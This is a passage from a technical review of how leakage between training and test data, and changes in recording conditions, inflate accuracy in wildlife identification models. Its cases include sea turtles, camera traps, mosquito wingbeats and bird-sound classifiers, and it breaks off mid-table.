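Adam and colleagues also tested pictures in which they had blanked out either the turtle or everything around it. With only the background visible, accuracy was 45.1% on the random split and 3.9% on the split by date. The surroundings were therefore enough to identify many encounters, but said little about a turtle met on another day. (The paper doesn't specify whether the team retrained the network on the altered pictures, so the 45.1% may show what the backgrounds contain rather than what the original network used.)

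With the background removed and only the turtle left, accuracy on the random split was still 59.5%, and accuracy on new days was only 14.3%. The gap was as large as with whole images, so the turtle's own pixels must also help to identify the encounter, perhaps through the tint that the water and light give its shell, or through its pose and distance from the camera. Cutting out the background would therefore not have solved the problem, which the paper describes mainly as overfitting to the background.

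Part of the drop in score on new days would remain even if the model used no shortcut, because the scale patterns on the left and right sides of a turtle's head differ. In a random split, a photograph of the left side will often have another left-side photograph from the same encounter in the training set. On a new day, the training set may contain only the right side, and even a model that matched scale patterns perfectly could fail. Comparing only photographs of the same side would show how much of the 18-point difference for heads comes from this. Whatever the cause, the score on new days is the relevant one for biologists who want to recognise a female when she returns to breed after two or three years.

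Several photographs of one encounter are still useful if they all stay in the test set. When the team identified the turtle in each encounter by a vote among the predictions for its photographs, accuracy on head photographs from new days rose from 69.2% to 88.4%.

### Grouping pictures that have no dates

Most collections of animal photographs lack the dates needed to split them by time. *WildlifeReID-10k* (Adam, Čermák and colleagues, 2024) combined 37 datasets, with 140,488 images of 10,772 individual animals in total. Most of these datasets had no timestamps, so the researchers tried to work out from the images themselves which ones came from the same encounter.

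They used DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, to turn each picture into an embedding. They linked any two pictures of the same animal whose embeddings had a similarity above a set threshold. If picture A is linked to B and B is linked to C, all three form one cluster, even if A and C are less alike. Every cluster went into training, and the test pictures came only from pictures without a close match.

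The team checked the clustering method on datasets that did have dates. Of the clusters with two pictures, 97.5% contained pictures from a single date, compared with 77.4% of clusters with six or more. Pictures grouped together therefore usually belong together, but the check doesn't measure how many pictures from the same encounter the method fails to group. For example, two photographs of a turtle from opposite sides may be taken in the same water and light on the same day, but not be similar enough to link.

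The effect on accuracy suggests it may miss a lot. The team tested MiewID, an existing model for recognising individual animals, on both kinds of data.

| Datasets | Random split | Stricter split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dates, split by time | 81.5% | 69.2% | 12.3 points |
| Without dates, split by similarity | 80.8% | 79.3% | 1.5 points |

The undated datasets may contain less leakage, since they cover different species and many of the animals lived in captivity. Or the similarity split may have left most of the leakage in place. Applying it to the dated datasets and comparing the score with 69.2% would help decide between these explanations. Until someone runs that test, similarity clustering is reasonable for removing near-copies but a poor substitute for splitting by date. The paper warns that the clusters may not match real encounters.

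### Neighbouring fragments of one call

Sound recordings can produce far more near-copies. The audit in *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* used 1,216 labelled calls of 24 classes of birds and frogs, from 1,132 one-minute recordings made in Puerto Rico. It cut the sound into frames of 512 samples, or about 11 milliseconds at the 48 kHz rate of the study's spectrograms. A random forest then predicted the species from each frame's 13 MFCCs, which summarise its spectrum. Its accuracy was 70% when frames were split at random and 41% when all frames from a recording stayed on the same side of the split.

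A one-second call contains more than 90 such frames. If 80% of frames go into training at random, a test frame from the middle of a call has a training frame directly before or after it 96% of the time. The pitch of the call and the noise behind it hardly change in a hundredth of a second, so the two frames have almost the same 13 numbers, and the forest can give the test frame its neighbour's label. Most of the recordings contain only one labelled call, so the forest could also identify the species from a frame containing only background noise, by matching it to training frames from the same recording.

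The study attributes the 29-point difference to frames from the same calls being in both the training and test sets. This is surely broadly right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the call from that of the background. Testing on frames from just before each call, as Tolkova and colleagues did with right whales, would help separate them. The 41% may still overestimate performance at a new site, because recordings from one site could be in both sets.

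An error of this size can change which method looks best. When recordings stayed together, a random forest that used measurements from the whole call was right 58% of the time, and the study's best models were right about 75% of the time. Someone who saw only the results from the random split would conclude that 11 milliseconds of sound are enough to identify a species almost as accurately as the best models.

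### A later month at the same camera

Splitting data by burst or recording keeps the closest copies from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the two sets can still contain data from the same week. Whether that matters depends on how the model will be used. Jeon and colleagues, who studied 546 camera traps, instead tested models on images from a later period at the same camera.

The cameras came from 17 datasets, and each had more than 1,000 usable pictures spanning at least six months. Jeon and colleagues divided each camera's pictures into intervals of 30 days and merged any with fewer than 200 pictures into a neighbouring interval. They trained the model on labelled pictures from all intervals so far, tested it on the next one, then added that interval's training pictures and moved on. They also trained a comparison model on labelled pictures from every interval, including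 those used for testing, while keeping each burst on one side of the split. At the 20 cameras they studied most closely, the best training method gave these results:

| Labelled pictures from the camera available for training | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Those from earlier intervals | 82.2% |
| Those from all intervals, including the one tested | 90.4% |

These figures come from the same cameras but measure different things. The first is close to a test at a new site, although the model had a list of the species to expect. The second estimates how useful past labels will be in the coming month. The third applies when people have labelled some of a period's pictures and want the model to label the rest. A team that split its archive by burst and reported 90.4% would overstate next month's performance by about 8 points.

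Part of that difference comes from the amount of training data rather than the passage of time. The model in the bottom row always has the camera's full set of training pictures, whereas the one above it starts with pictures from a single interval. Training both on equal numbers of pictures would show how large that part is.

Time also matters because both the scenery and the animals change. To measure the change in animals, the team added up the absolute differences in each species' share of the pictures between one interval and the next. At one camera the average total was 0.77, which means about 39% of the pictures would have to show a different species to match the next interval's mix. At another it was 0.12, or about 6%. Even a model that ignored the scenery would be given a substantially different mix of species each month at the first camera.

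An earlier version of a model sometimes does better on the next interval than the newest one. On 50 cameras, the continually updated model averaged 79.8%. Choosing the best of the current and earlier versions for each interval raised this to 86.1%. That figure is too optimistic, because the team used the test answers to choose the versions, and the best of many versions will look good partly by luck. But it fits the team's suggestion that the next month may resemble the same season last year more than it resembles the previous month.

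A test at new sites would not detect any of this. A model that has learned the rocks and bushes in one camera's view may also do well there for months but fail at the next camera. The alternate-day split that Beery and colleagues used tests neither later periods nor new sites, because its test days fall between training days at the same locations.

### Choosing what to keep together

The rule that follows is to keep together whatever will be new when the model is in use.

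| Planned use | What to keep on one side of the split |
|---|---|
| Finish sorting an archive after labelling a sample | Each burst or recording |
| Recognise an individual when it returns | Each encounter or day |
| Sort next season's pictures from the same cameras | Whole seasons, with the latest for testing |
| Sort pictures from new cameras | Each site, with all its dates |

A strict split can be wrong for the task. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* distinguishes two tasks: recognising a class in new subjects, which requires holding out whole subjects, and recognising a known subject, which requires new recordings of that subject. In one dataset it examined, each of five subjects took part in a single session, and a shuffle had divided the repetitions between training and test. With only one session per subject, no split of that dataset could show whether a model would recognise the same subjects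 on another day.

Data often need to be split into training and test sets by a unit larger than a single photograph, video or sound clip. In *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026), a motion-triggered device sometimes made several videos of one insect that kept stopping and starting. Splitting by video would have put the same insect in both sets, so the study kept all data from the same device and day in one set. Even a day can be too short, since chiffchaffs' territories were still recognisable from background sound one day later.

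A dataset can also group pictures differently for splitting data and for counting animals. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a dataset of crop-damaging wildlife in Japan, treats pictures up to 120 seconds apart as one burst, to prevent leakage, and pictures up to 30 minutes apart as one event, to avoid counting an animal twice. The shorter limit covers the usual delay before a camera fires again, but it would separate pictures of a boar that feeds in front of a camera for 20 minutes with a few pauses. If a split has to stay within one site, the 30-minute event would be safer for both purposes.

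A model can still use the capture date when its training and test data come from different dates. *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling* (2024) used the date to estimate separately how likely each turtle was, before the system looked at the animal. The system trained on encounters before 2020, and the date still improved identification on later ones. With this split, the date has to help on new encounters, whereas in a random split it can simply identify the encounter.

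### Fewer independent tests

Splitting data by larger units, such as whole recording sessions, leaves fewer units for the test. The Université de Toulon's *Biosonar* (2023), a contest to detect dolphin clicks, supplied about 23,000 training clips from eight recording sessions and just under 1,000 test clips from two others. The organisers kept the sessions separate because they wanted models that work in any session. But results from two sessions are very weak evidence of how a model will perform in another, however many clips the two contain.

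A standard formula roughly estimates the loss. A test with *n* clips in groups of *m* gives about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent clips, where *ρ* measures how strongly clips in the same group tend to be right or wrong together, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (complete agreement). With 1,000 clips split evenly between two sessions and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the test is equivalent to only about 20 independent clips. For an accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 19. Two sessions are also too few to estimate *ρ* reliably, so the true margin is uncertain.

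Grouping the clips reveals uncertainty that was already there when they were counted as 1,000 separate tests. In the British camera-trap test, DeepFaune scored 2.6 points higher than DeepFaune-UK v1.2 on about 20,000 images. If the images were independent, each score would have a margin of error of only about 0.4 points. *Standing on Open Shoulders* instead estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing contributors at random, with all their images, and recalculating the difference. By that method, the 2.6-point lead was not statistically significant.

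With few groups, a split can also be unbalanced by chance. At six of the 546 cameras, a model trained on all intervals did more than 10 points worse than one not trained on that camera. Jeon and colleagues traced this to the grouping of bursts, which could leave mostly daytime pictures for training and mostly night-time ones for the test. Rotating the groups through the test set reduces this risk. The biodiversity-index study did this with five sets of recordings, and its 41% figure varied by only about 2 points between them.

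Labelling more frames from the same days does little to narrow the margin of error, so a team with a fixed budget should usually label fewer pictures per day and cover more days. *WildlifeReID-10k* includes only every hundredth frame from a set of polar bear videos. The full set would have added about 140,000 images, as many as the rest of the collection, but all of them show the same 13 bears.

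## Mosquito species tied to microphones and enclosures

BioDCASE (2026), a contest for models that analyse animal sounds, published 271,380 clips of mosquitoes to test whether a model still recognises a species when the device or surroundings change. However, 97.9% of the clips come from a single recording condition. The species matters because *Anopheles* mosquitoes can carry malaria, and some *Aedes* mosquitoes carry dengue and yellow fever. Health agencies usually trap mosquitoes and identify them by hand, which is slow, so reliable identification from phone recordings would let them cover many more places.

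### What a wingbeat reveals

A flying mosquito produces a tone whose lowest frequency, the fundamental, equals the number of wingbeats per second. The tone also has harmonics at whole-number multiples of that frequency. A mosquito that beats its wings 550 times a second therefore produces sound at 550, 1,100 and 1,650 hertz.

In *Proximate determinants of the frequency of mosquito sounds*, Augustin, Zsebők and colleagues (2026) recorded 475 mosquitoes of 15 species, one at a time. Females averaged 517 hertz in *Aedes albopictus* and 324 hertz in *Culex pipiens*. But male *Culex pipiens* averaged 578 hertz, much closer to *Aedes* females than to females of their own species. Such overlaps are common; in *Infrared light sensors permit rapid recording of wingbeat frequency*, 26 of 29 species overlapped with at least one other.

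Pitch also rises with temperature, by about 12 hertz per degree in female *Aedes albopictus*. If a team records one species in a warm room and another in a cool one, part of the difference in pitch comes from the difference in temperature. Augustin and colleagues warn that recording species in systematically different environments creates "pseudo-species signals".

A classifier therefore needs more than pitch, but the rest of the tone depends more on the recording equipment than pitch does. Augustin and colleagues found no significant difference in the fundamental frequency between their two sets of equipment, which makes sense, since a microphone doesn't change how fast the wings beat. But a microphone with an uneven frequency response makes some harmonics louder or fainter relative to the fundamental.

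The enclosure also affects the recording. In *Using mobile phones as acoustic sensors for high-throughput mosquito surveillance*, Mukundarajan, Hol and colleagues (2017) recorded some mosquitoes in free flight and others in cups or bottles. A cup keeps the insect close to the phone, so the recording is louder and longer, but its walls also reflect the sound.

Device and enclosure often change together. *HumBugDB* (Kiskin, Sinka and colleagues, 2021) describes 20 hours of mosquito sound from several countries. All the recordings in cups were made with a field microphone at 44,100 samples per second, while all those in cages and around bednets were made with phones at 8,000 samples per second, a rate that can't capture anything above 4,000 hertz.

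Kiskin and colleagues also recorded background sound under the same conditions as the mosquitoes, so that a model could not detect mosquitoes by recognising the device. This doesn't prevent the same shortcut when the task is to identify species and each species has its own device. For that task, they used only wild mosquitoes recorded in cups in Tanzania with one type of microphone. This avoids the confound, but testing on those recordings can't show whether the model would work on phones in people's homes, which is the project's aim.

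In *Learning Domain-Robust Bioacoustic Representations for Mosquito Species Classification*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the kind of data that Kiskin and colleagues had avoided. All the training recordings of *Aedes albopictus* came from Thailand and those of the other species came from Tanzania, a nested design in which each class has its own conditions. The network recognised 99.79% of *Aedes albopictus* clips from the familiar source but only 41.40% of those from Brazil. A different training method raised recognition of the Brazilian clips to 74.92% but lowered recognition of clips from the familiar source to 92.81%.

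If the new method made the network rely less on the recording source, one would expect it to do worse on recordings from the source it was trained on and better on others, as it did. But these figures cover only *Aedes albopictus* clips, so a network that chose that label more often would also do better on the Brazilian ones. Ruling this out would require comparing how often each network mislabelled other species as *Aedes albopictus*.

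### Five conditions and nine species

The BioDCASE collection is less strictly nested, because every species occurs in at least two conditions. Hou, Zdravkovic and colleagues (2026) describe the data and the contest's baseline model in *BioDCASE 2026 Challenge Baseline for Cross-Domain Mosquito Species Classification*. They labelled the conditions D1 to D5 and, for each species, kept one out of training.

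| Species | Clips for training and tuning | Held-out test clips |
|---|---|---|
| *Aedes aegypti* | D1: 111, D4: 20, D5: 73,297 | D3: 192 |
| *Aedes albopictus* | D1: 73, D3: 17, D5: 16,575 | D2: 419 |
| *Culex quinquefasciatus* | D4: 12, D5: 64,838 | D1: 672 |
| *Culex pipiens* | D1: 59, D2: 60, D5: 26,660 | D3: 68 |
| *Anopheles gambiae* | D5: 42,298 | D1: 818 |
| *Anopheles arabiensis* | D5: 19,005 | D1: 1,820 |
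| *Anopheles dirus* | D1: 87 | D4: 40 |
| *Anopheles minimus* | D1: 200, D3: 200, D4: 51 | D2: 99 |
| *Anopheles stephensi* | D1: 200, D2: 200, D3: 200 | D4: 74 |

A held-out condition is new only for that species, because the training data includes other mosquitoes recorded in all five conditions. In D2, for example, the training clips are of *Culex pipiens* and *Anopheles stephensi*, while the held-out clips are of *Aedes albopictus* and *Anopheles minimus*. A model that chose only among the species in each condition's training clips would misclassify every held-out clip.

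This makes the test closer to a background swap than to a test at a new site. The background at an entirely new site might cause a model to make errors, but the model could not have learned a false link between that background and particular species.

D5 is probably the Wingbeats database, which Fanioudakis, Geismar and Potamitis recorded at a breeding facility in Germany and described in *Mosquito wingbeat analysis and classification using deep learning* (2018). Neither the contest paper nor BioDCASE's dataset record names the original collections, but D5 and Wingbeats both have the same six species, clips of about 0.63 seconds and 19,297 recordings of *Anopheles arabiensis*.

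Most of the corpus appears to have been recorded with an optical sensor rather than a microphone. Fanioudakis and colleagues moved one such sensor, which measures how a mosquito's wings interrupt a beam of light, from cage to cage. This removed differences between devices, but each species still had its own cage and recording days. Their best network was 96% accurate on a random split, which can't separate the effect of species from the effects of cage and day. *MONSTER* (2025), a collection of benchmark datasets, still splits these recordings at random.

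### What the baseline's results show

The contest baseline, a small neural network trained from scratch, had a balanced accuracy of 0.881 under familiar conditions and 0.175 under held-out ones, where random guessing would give 0.111.

The 0.881 is almost entirely a score on D5, which supplied all but 36 of the 23,015 familiar test clips. It covers only six of the nine species, because there are no familiar test clips of *Anopheles dirus*, *An. minimus* or *An. stephensi*. Their absence can't explain much of the gap, though. On held-out clips, the baseline recognised 42% of *An. stephensi* and no *An. dirus*. Even if it also missed every *An. minimus*, its average over the other six species would be only about 0.19.

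Hou and colleagues set out to learn whether models use the sound of the species or of the recording condition. Their results show that the gap is large, but they didn't test which cues the network used. For example, they didn't run a background-only test or check whether the network's wrong answers were species recorded in the same condition in its training data.

Other differences could also have lowered the score. The network trained on excerpts of at most two seconds but was tested on whole clips. Almost all the familiar test clips last about 0.63 seconds, whereas the held-out clips of *Anopheles dirus* average 44 seconds. If D5 does come from an optical sensor, the network also had to apply what it learned from optical recordings to sound recordings for many of the held-out clips. The harmonics may have different relative strengths in the two kinds of recording, so a network could fail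 even if it had learned only the wingbeat.

The baseline may also have been unusually sensitive to the recording condition, because it was trained to predict the condition as well as the species. Hou and colleagues intended the second task as an additional training signal, not as a way to make the network insensitive to the condition. They don't report results for a baseline trained without it.

### Using a bird-sound model without changing it

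In *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites*, Yucheng Gong and colleagues tested several remedies on the same split. Most of their experiments used Perch 2.0, a model that van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained to identify species from labelled recordings of birds and other animals.

Gong and colleagues left this model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on mosquitoes. Perch turned each clip into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and the classifier predicted the species from these numbers. Training the classifier took a few minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

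| Model and training | Balanced accuracy under held-out conditions |
|---|---|
| Contest baseline | 0.175 |
| Perch 2.0, fine-tuned | 0.215 |
| Frozen Perch, linear classifier | 0.241 |
| Frozen Perch, small network, species loss only | 0.232 |
| Frozen Perch, small network, species loss and alignment | 0.296 |
| Frozen Perch, small network, all six training terms | 0.305 |
| Frozen Perch, small network, all terms except alignment | 0.213 |

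Frozen features and a small classifier seem to account for only about half of the improvement from 0.175 to 0.305, although the paper's abstract attributes the improvement to them. In the table, the frozen model reached 0.232 or 0.241 with no special training terms, depending on the classifier.

Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model itself, here on the mosquito clips. The fine-tuned model scored 0.215, below even the simplest classifier on frozen embeddings. Since more than 99% of the training clips come from D5, fine-tuning may adapt the model to that condition and weaken features that work elsewhere. Gong and colleagues suggest something similar but did not test it. Their fine-tuned model also used a different training method from the frozen one, so freezing may not explain the whole difference. In a single run, accuracy under held-out conditions gradually fell as they made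 more of the model trainable, which is better evidence but needs repeating.

Averaging Perch's predictions with those of another bird-sound model didn't help either. It lowered the score from 0.296 to 0.281 and did worse in all five paired runs.

### Making the conditions look alike

The six-term objective adds five terms to the ordinary species loss. Two train the classifier to identify the genus and the recording condition. Another brings clips of the same species closer together in the classifier's internal representation. The remaining two, CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), make the representations of clips from different conditions more similar. CORAL, which had helped slightly on camera traps, matches only how much the features vary and how they vary together, while MMD compares their whole distributions.

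MMD starts with a measure of similarity between two clips, *k*, which is 1 when their representations are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For clips *a* and *a′* from condition A and *b* and *b′* from condition B, it is:

MMD²(A, B) = average *k*(*a*, *a′*) + average *k*(*b*, *b′*) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*)

The first two averages measure how similar clips are within each condition, and the last measures how similar they are across conditions. If the averages are 0.8 within A, 0.7 within B and 0.3 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. If training mixes the two groups until the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55, MMD² falls to 0.1. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Gong and colleagues averaged MMD² over pairs of conditions and added it to the species loss with a weight of 0.25, so the classifier had to separate the species while keeping the conditions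 mixed.

Removing MMD from the full objective lowered accuracy by 0.092, while removing any one of the other four terms tested caused no clear loss. Adding MMD to the species loss alone raised accuracy by only 0.064, from 0.232 to 0.296. Without MMD, the classifier trained with the other terms performed slightly worse than the one trained with the species loss alone, so part of the 0.092 drop is harm from those terms that MMD had prevented.

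MMD's benefit is a little surprising because the conditions contain different species. *Anopheles minimus* and *An. stephensi* make up 96% of the training clips in D3 and none in D5. Aligning these two conditions therefore also pushes those species towards the six in D5. In a fully nested dataset, where each condition has one species of its own, perfect alignment would make the species indistinguishable.

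Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by comparing clips only with others of the same species. This requires each species to appear in several training conditions. In the training set here, *Anopheles gambiae* and *An. arabiensis* appear only in D5 and *An. dirus* only in D1, so there would be nothing to align for three of the nine species.

Gong and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could predict the condition from Perch's frozen embeddings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.874, where chance is 0.20. Some of this accuracy comes from differences between species, since species and condition are correlated. From the clip counts, I estimate that species alone could give a balanced accuracy of about 0.55, so the embeddings must also contain a good deal of information about the device or surroundings.

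This still doesn't show that MMD worked by removing that information. A direct test would be to train the small network with and without MMD, then try to predict the condition from each version's internal representation. If MMD made the condition much harder to predict while improving species accuracy, that would support the explanation.

### Repeating the rare conditions

Gong and colleagues sampled rare conditions more often, a common remedy for uneven data, so that D5 would no longer dominate training. They compared this with ordinary random sampling, using the species loss and MMD in both cases.

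Rebalancing lowered accuracy by 0.071 for Perch and by 0.056 for BEATs, another strong sound model, but raised it by 0.034 for HuBERT, which was trained on human speech and did poorly on mosquitoes. Within HuBERT, accuracy rose by 0.034 with embeddings from the last layer, which were the weakest, but fell by 0.051 with those from an earlier, better layer. Because both layers belong to the same model and share its original training data, differences between Perch and HuBERT can't fully explain the reversal.

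Repeating a few clips can teach a model their accidental features. D4 has only 83 clips for training and tuning, 12 of them of *Culex quinquefasciatus*. If each condition supplied a fifth of the examples, a training pass with as many examples as there are clips in total would use each D4 clip nearly 600 times. The 12 *Culex* clips would appear about 7,000 times in total. If a fan was running during several of them, the model would train on thousands of examples of this species with fan hum. Seven thousand separate recordings would probably include many without a fan, but repeating the same 12 clips adds no new background sound.

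The split in this corpus makes the problem worse. Under ordinary sampling, D2 supplies about 0.1% of the examples, so the model gains almost nothing by learning which species occur there. Equal sampling raises that share to 20%, which makes it very useful in training to associate D2 with *Culex pipiens* or *Anopheles stephensi*. Both labels are wrong for every held-out clip from D2. The model wouldn't have linked a new site to any species, so rebalancing might do less harm there.

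Equal sampling also changes the mix of species. *Anopheles dirus*, *minimus* and *stephensi* would rise from 0.5% of the clips for training and tuning to about 60% of the examples. *Anopheles gambiae* and *arabiensis*, which occur only in D5, would fall from 25% to 5%. This could help a weak model that had mostly ignored the rare species and hurt a strong one that had learned the common species well. It might also explain why seven of the eight sets of embeddings had similar scores after rebalancing, between 0.175 and 0.195.

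The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from accidental features of repeated clips. Gong and colleagues favour that explanation but say they did not test it. They did test whether rebalancing most harmed the embeddings that reveal the condition most clearly, and found that it did not. A better experiment would keep each species' share of the examples fixed while changing the shares of the conditions. That is possible only for species with several training conditions, which again excludes *Anopheles gambiae*, *arabiensis* and *dirus*.

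### How far to trust the remedies

A balanced accuracy of 0.305 is nearly three times chance, but accuracy varied widely between species. One trained version of the classifier, which scored 0.302 overall, recognised 90% of held-out *Culex pipiens* clips, 1.5% of *Anopheles gambiae* clips and none of the 40 *Anopheles dirus* clips. It labelled almost half of the *Anopheles gambiae* clips as *Aedes aegypti*, so it would warn a health agency of dengue mosquitoes when malaria mosquitoes were present.

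Gong and colleagues suggest that identifying only the genus may be more realistic, since balanced accuracy then rises to 0.504. Chance accuracy also rises, from 0.111 to 0.333, because there are three possible answers instead of nine. The species classifier covers about 21% of the distance from chance to a perfect score and the genus version about 26%, a modest improvement. With the genus version, 47% of *Anopheles* clips still received the wrong genus.

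Acting only on confident predictions doesn't solve the problem either. The classifier's average confidence on *Anopheles dirus* was 0.73, even though it was wrong every time. Keeping only the most confident 40% of predictions raised balanced accuracy from 0.302 to 0.333, but keeping only the top 5% lowered it to 0.267.

The small margins of error also understate the uncertainty in the comparisons between remedies. They come from training the same model several times with different random starting points, so they don't include variation between recording conditions. The held-out test has 4,202 clips but only nine combinations of species and condition. The average would fall by 0.071 if one species lost 64 percentage points and the other eight stayed the same. A different choice of held-out conditions could easily change the size of such an effect, and perhaps its direction.

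For a monitoring programme with similar data, I would start with a frozen model and try adding MMD, since both take little compute. I would not assume that either will work at the next site. The team that chose the training terms had developed its system for this contest, and Gong and colleagues found that MMD alone did not match the full objective with HuBERT.

Researchers could use the existing data to imitate a new site more closely by training on four of the five conditions, testing on the fifth, and repeating this for each condition. Every species occurs in at least two conditions, so the training data would always include every species but never the test condition. BioDCASE lets participants make their own splits, and the file names already give the species and condition of every clip.

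## Bird-sound models and soundscape measures across recorders and regions

The best mosquito classifiers in that contest used embeddings from Perch, a model made mainly for birds. Perch and its best-known rival, BirdNET, have a similar problem with bird sounds, because most of their training recordings were made differently from the recordings that monitoring programmes use them to analyse.

### Focal recordings and soundscapes

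In a focal recording, a person points a directional microphone at one bird. A soundscape comes from an unattended recorder that picks up sound from every direction, so it also contains distant birds, several species at once, wind and traffic.

BirdNET and Perch 2.0 both learn mainly from focal recordings. *DeepForestSound* (2026), which compares detectors for African forests, reports that BirdNET was trained on millions of labelled bird vocalisations, mostly from the archives Xeno-canto and the Macaulay Library. *Perch 2.0* reports 1.54 million training recordings for its model, including about 896,000 from Xeno-canto and 572,000 from iNaturalist, another site where volunteers upload recordings.

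Soundscapes would match the intended use better, but too few are labelled. Xeno-canto covers more than 10,000 species, and each recording is labelled with the name of its bird. To label a soundscape, experts have to mark every call, including overlapping ones. Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) report in *BIRB* that each of their soundscape collections took hundreds of hours of work, and each covers only one region.

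Focal archives also have the advantage that thousands of people contribute to them with different microphones, so a common species is recorded against many backgrounds. A rare species with a few recordings from one or two people is more like the chiffchaffs, each of which was recorded against the background of its own territory.

### The same species on both kinds of recording

Hamer and colleagues trained several networks on Xeno-canto, then gave each one up to 16 example clips of a species. Each network averaged the embeddings of the examples and ranked all the clips in a collection by similarity to that average. The table gives the results for one of the best networks with 16 examples.

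| Region | Species in the training data? | AUC, focal clips | AUC, soundscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Yes, ten recordings each | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | No | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Hawai'i | No | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The examples also came from Xeno-canto, so a focal clip can rank high because it shares a microphone or location with one of them, not only because it contains the same bird. Even a crude method that compares summaries of the sound computed without training scored 0.60 on Hawaiian focal clips, compared with 0.47 on soundscapes. It may have matched clips by the pitch of the birds or by the recordists' equipment, and the scores don't show which.

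A different mix of species could also explain part of the fall. To test this, the team set aside some Xeno-canto recordings and matched their species proportions to those of soundscapes from Pennsylvania. On average, changing the mix mattered less than changing the kind of recording, but this varied by species. The network ranked chestnut-sided warblers equally well in every case. For American goldfinches, most of the loss came with the change of recording, while for scarlet tanagers, most of it came with the change of mix.

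"Kind of recording" still combines distance, noise, overlapping calls and equipment. *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance* (Gharibyan and Krishnamachari, 2026) varied only the distance. The researchers played excerpts from 20 species through a loudspeaker in Glendale, California, and recorded them with a single home-built recorder at seven distances, from 1 to 48 feet (0.3 to 15 metres). BirdNET named 19 or 20 of the 20 species up to 24 feet, 18 at 36 feet and 16 at 48 feet. When the researchers also gave BirdNET the location, it named 19 at 36 feet and 18 at 48 feet.

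These are small differences on 20 clips. The playback was only about 67 decibels at one foot, so the distances wouldn't apply to a loud bird. The excerpts came from the Macaulay Library, and BirdNET's training data may include some of them. That would raise its scores at every distance but wouldn't explain why they fell.

### How newer models perform on soundscapes

Developers now compare their models on *BirdSet* (Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with about 528,000 Xeno-canto recordings for training and more than 400 hours of labelled soundscapes from eight projects. The best network in the original study had an average AUC of 0.85, but its scores ranged from 0.93 in New York State to 0.72 in Peru. In Peru, the species it ranked first was calling in only 36% of five-second clips.

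Rauch and colleagues attribute the low scores in Peru and Hawai'i to overlapping calls and to local noise that is rare in focal recordings. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they did not analyse what causes the errors. Peru also has 132 species to tell apart, compared with 81 in New York.

Another possible cause is that a network has to learn thousands of species that don't occur in the test region. BirdSet therefore also offers training sets limited to each region's species. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses these sets to attribute differences in performance to the gap between focal recordings and soundscapes. The sets rule out unseen species as an explanation, but everything else about the recordings still changes at once. In the original BirdSet study, the best network's average AUC was about the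 same with this narrower training, at 0.83.

Perch 2.0 raised the average AUC to 0.908, from 0.839 for the first version of Perch. Its top guess was right for 66.5% of clips, up from 61.3%. The benchmark has no matching test on focal recordings, so it is unclear whether the model narrowed the gap between focal recordings and the benchmark's test recordings or became better at recognising birds in both. BirdNET has no score in the original comparison because Rauch and colleagues suspected that its training data included some of the test recordings.

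Two features of Perch 2.0's training are relevant to confounds. Its developers mixed several recordings into one training clip, much as in the chiffchaff study. They also trained the network to tell which of the 1.5 million recordings a five-second clip came from. The background and the microphone are useful for that, so this task encourages the network to keep information about the recording condition. (The bird's own song helps too.)

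An automated search for the best settings, which evaluated networks partly on soundscapes, gave the task a substantial weight in the first phase of training and a lower one in the second, even though one might expect the task to hurt performance on soundscapes. The network already had an AUC of 0.902 after the first phase. An embedding can apparently contain a good deal about the recording and still work on a different kind of recording.

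### Different recorders in the same place

To isolate the effect of the device, researchers need to record the same sounds from the same spot with different recorders. Gharibyan and Krishnamachari describe an experiment that comes close, in which Pérez-Granados broadcast the calls of three species from 10 to 150 metres away and tested BirdNET on several types of recorder. BirdNET detected an average of 92.2% of the calls at up to 50 metres and 34.9% beyond that, but the results did not differ significantly between recorder types.

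For these species, distance had a large effect and the device had no detectable effect, though a small one is still possible. Results might differ for species with very high-pitched calls, since Lapp and colleagues found that a recorder's housing mattered most above 10 kilohertz.

In a less formal test, participants in the workshop behind *Full-Stack Bioacoustics* (2022) set up two kinds of recorder, an AudioMoth and a Bugg, on the roof of the Naturalis museum. The recorders produced very different soundscapes, and air conditioning dominated the AudioMoth's recordings. The workshop report attributes this to the devices' slightly different positions and to how they had been used before. The Bugg also saved its sound as mp3 files, which discard some detail.

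The hum in the AudioMoth's recordings is weak evidence about the microphones, because being slightly nearer to a fan could have caused it. Swapping the two recorders halfway through would have shown whether the hum stayed at the same spot, because of the position, or moved with the AudioMoth, because of the device.

Animals that carry their own recorders present the same difficulty. In *On-bird Sound Recordings*, Stowell, Benetos and Gill (2018) fitted jackdaws with microphone backpacks and trained models to recognise activities such as flying and walking. Scores were substantially lower when the test birds had supplied no training recordings than in an otherwise similar test where they had. Stowell and colleagues attribute this to differences between the birds, their backpacks or both. If the birds had exchanged backpacks, the team could have tested the models on a familiar bird wearing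 an unfamiliar backpack.

### Estimating diversity from the whole soundscape

Some researchers estimate the diversity of a place from its overall sound, without identifying species, because species classifiers need many labelled examples and work best on common animals. Sethi, Bick and colleagues (2023), in *Limits to the accurate and generalizable use of soundscapes to monitor biodiversity*, tested this approach on 8,023 recordings, each paired with a list of the birds that people had found at the same place and time.

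The team described each recording with 60 acoustic indices, which are formulas for properties such as how evenly the sound energy is spread over time and pitch. They also described it with a 128-number embedding from VGGish, a network trained on general audio. They then trained a random forest on a random 70% of each dataset to predict the number of bird species from the embedding, and tested it on the rest.

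| Dataset | Sites | Recordings | Recorder | R² within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
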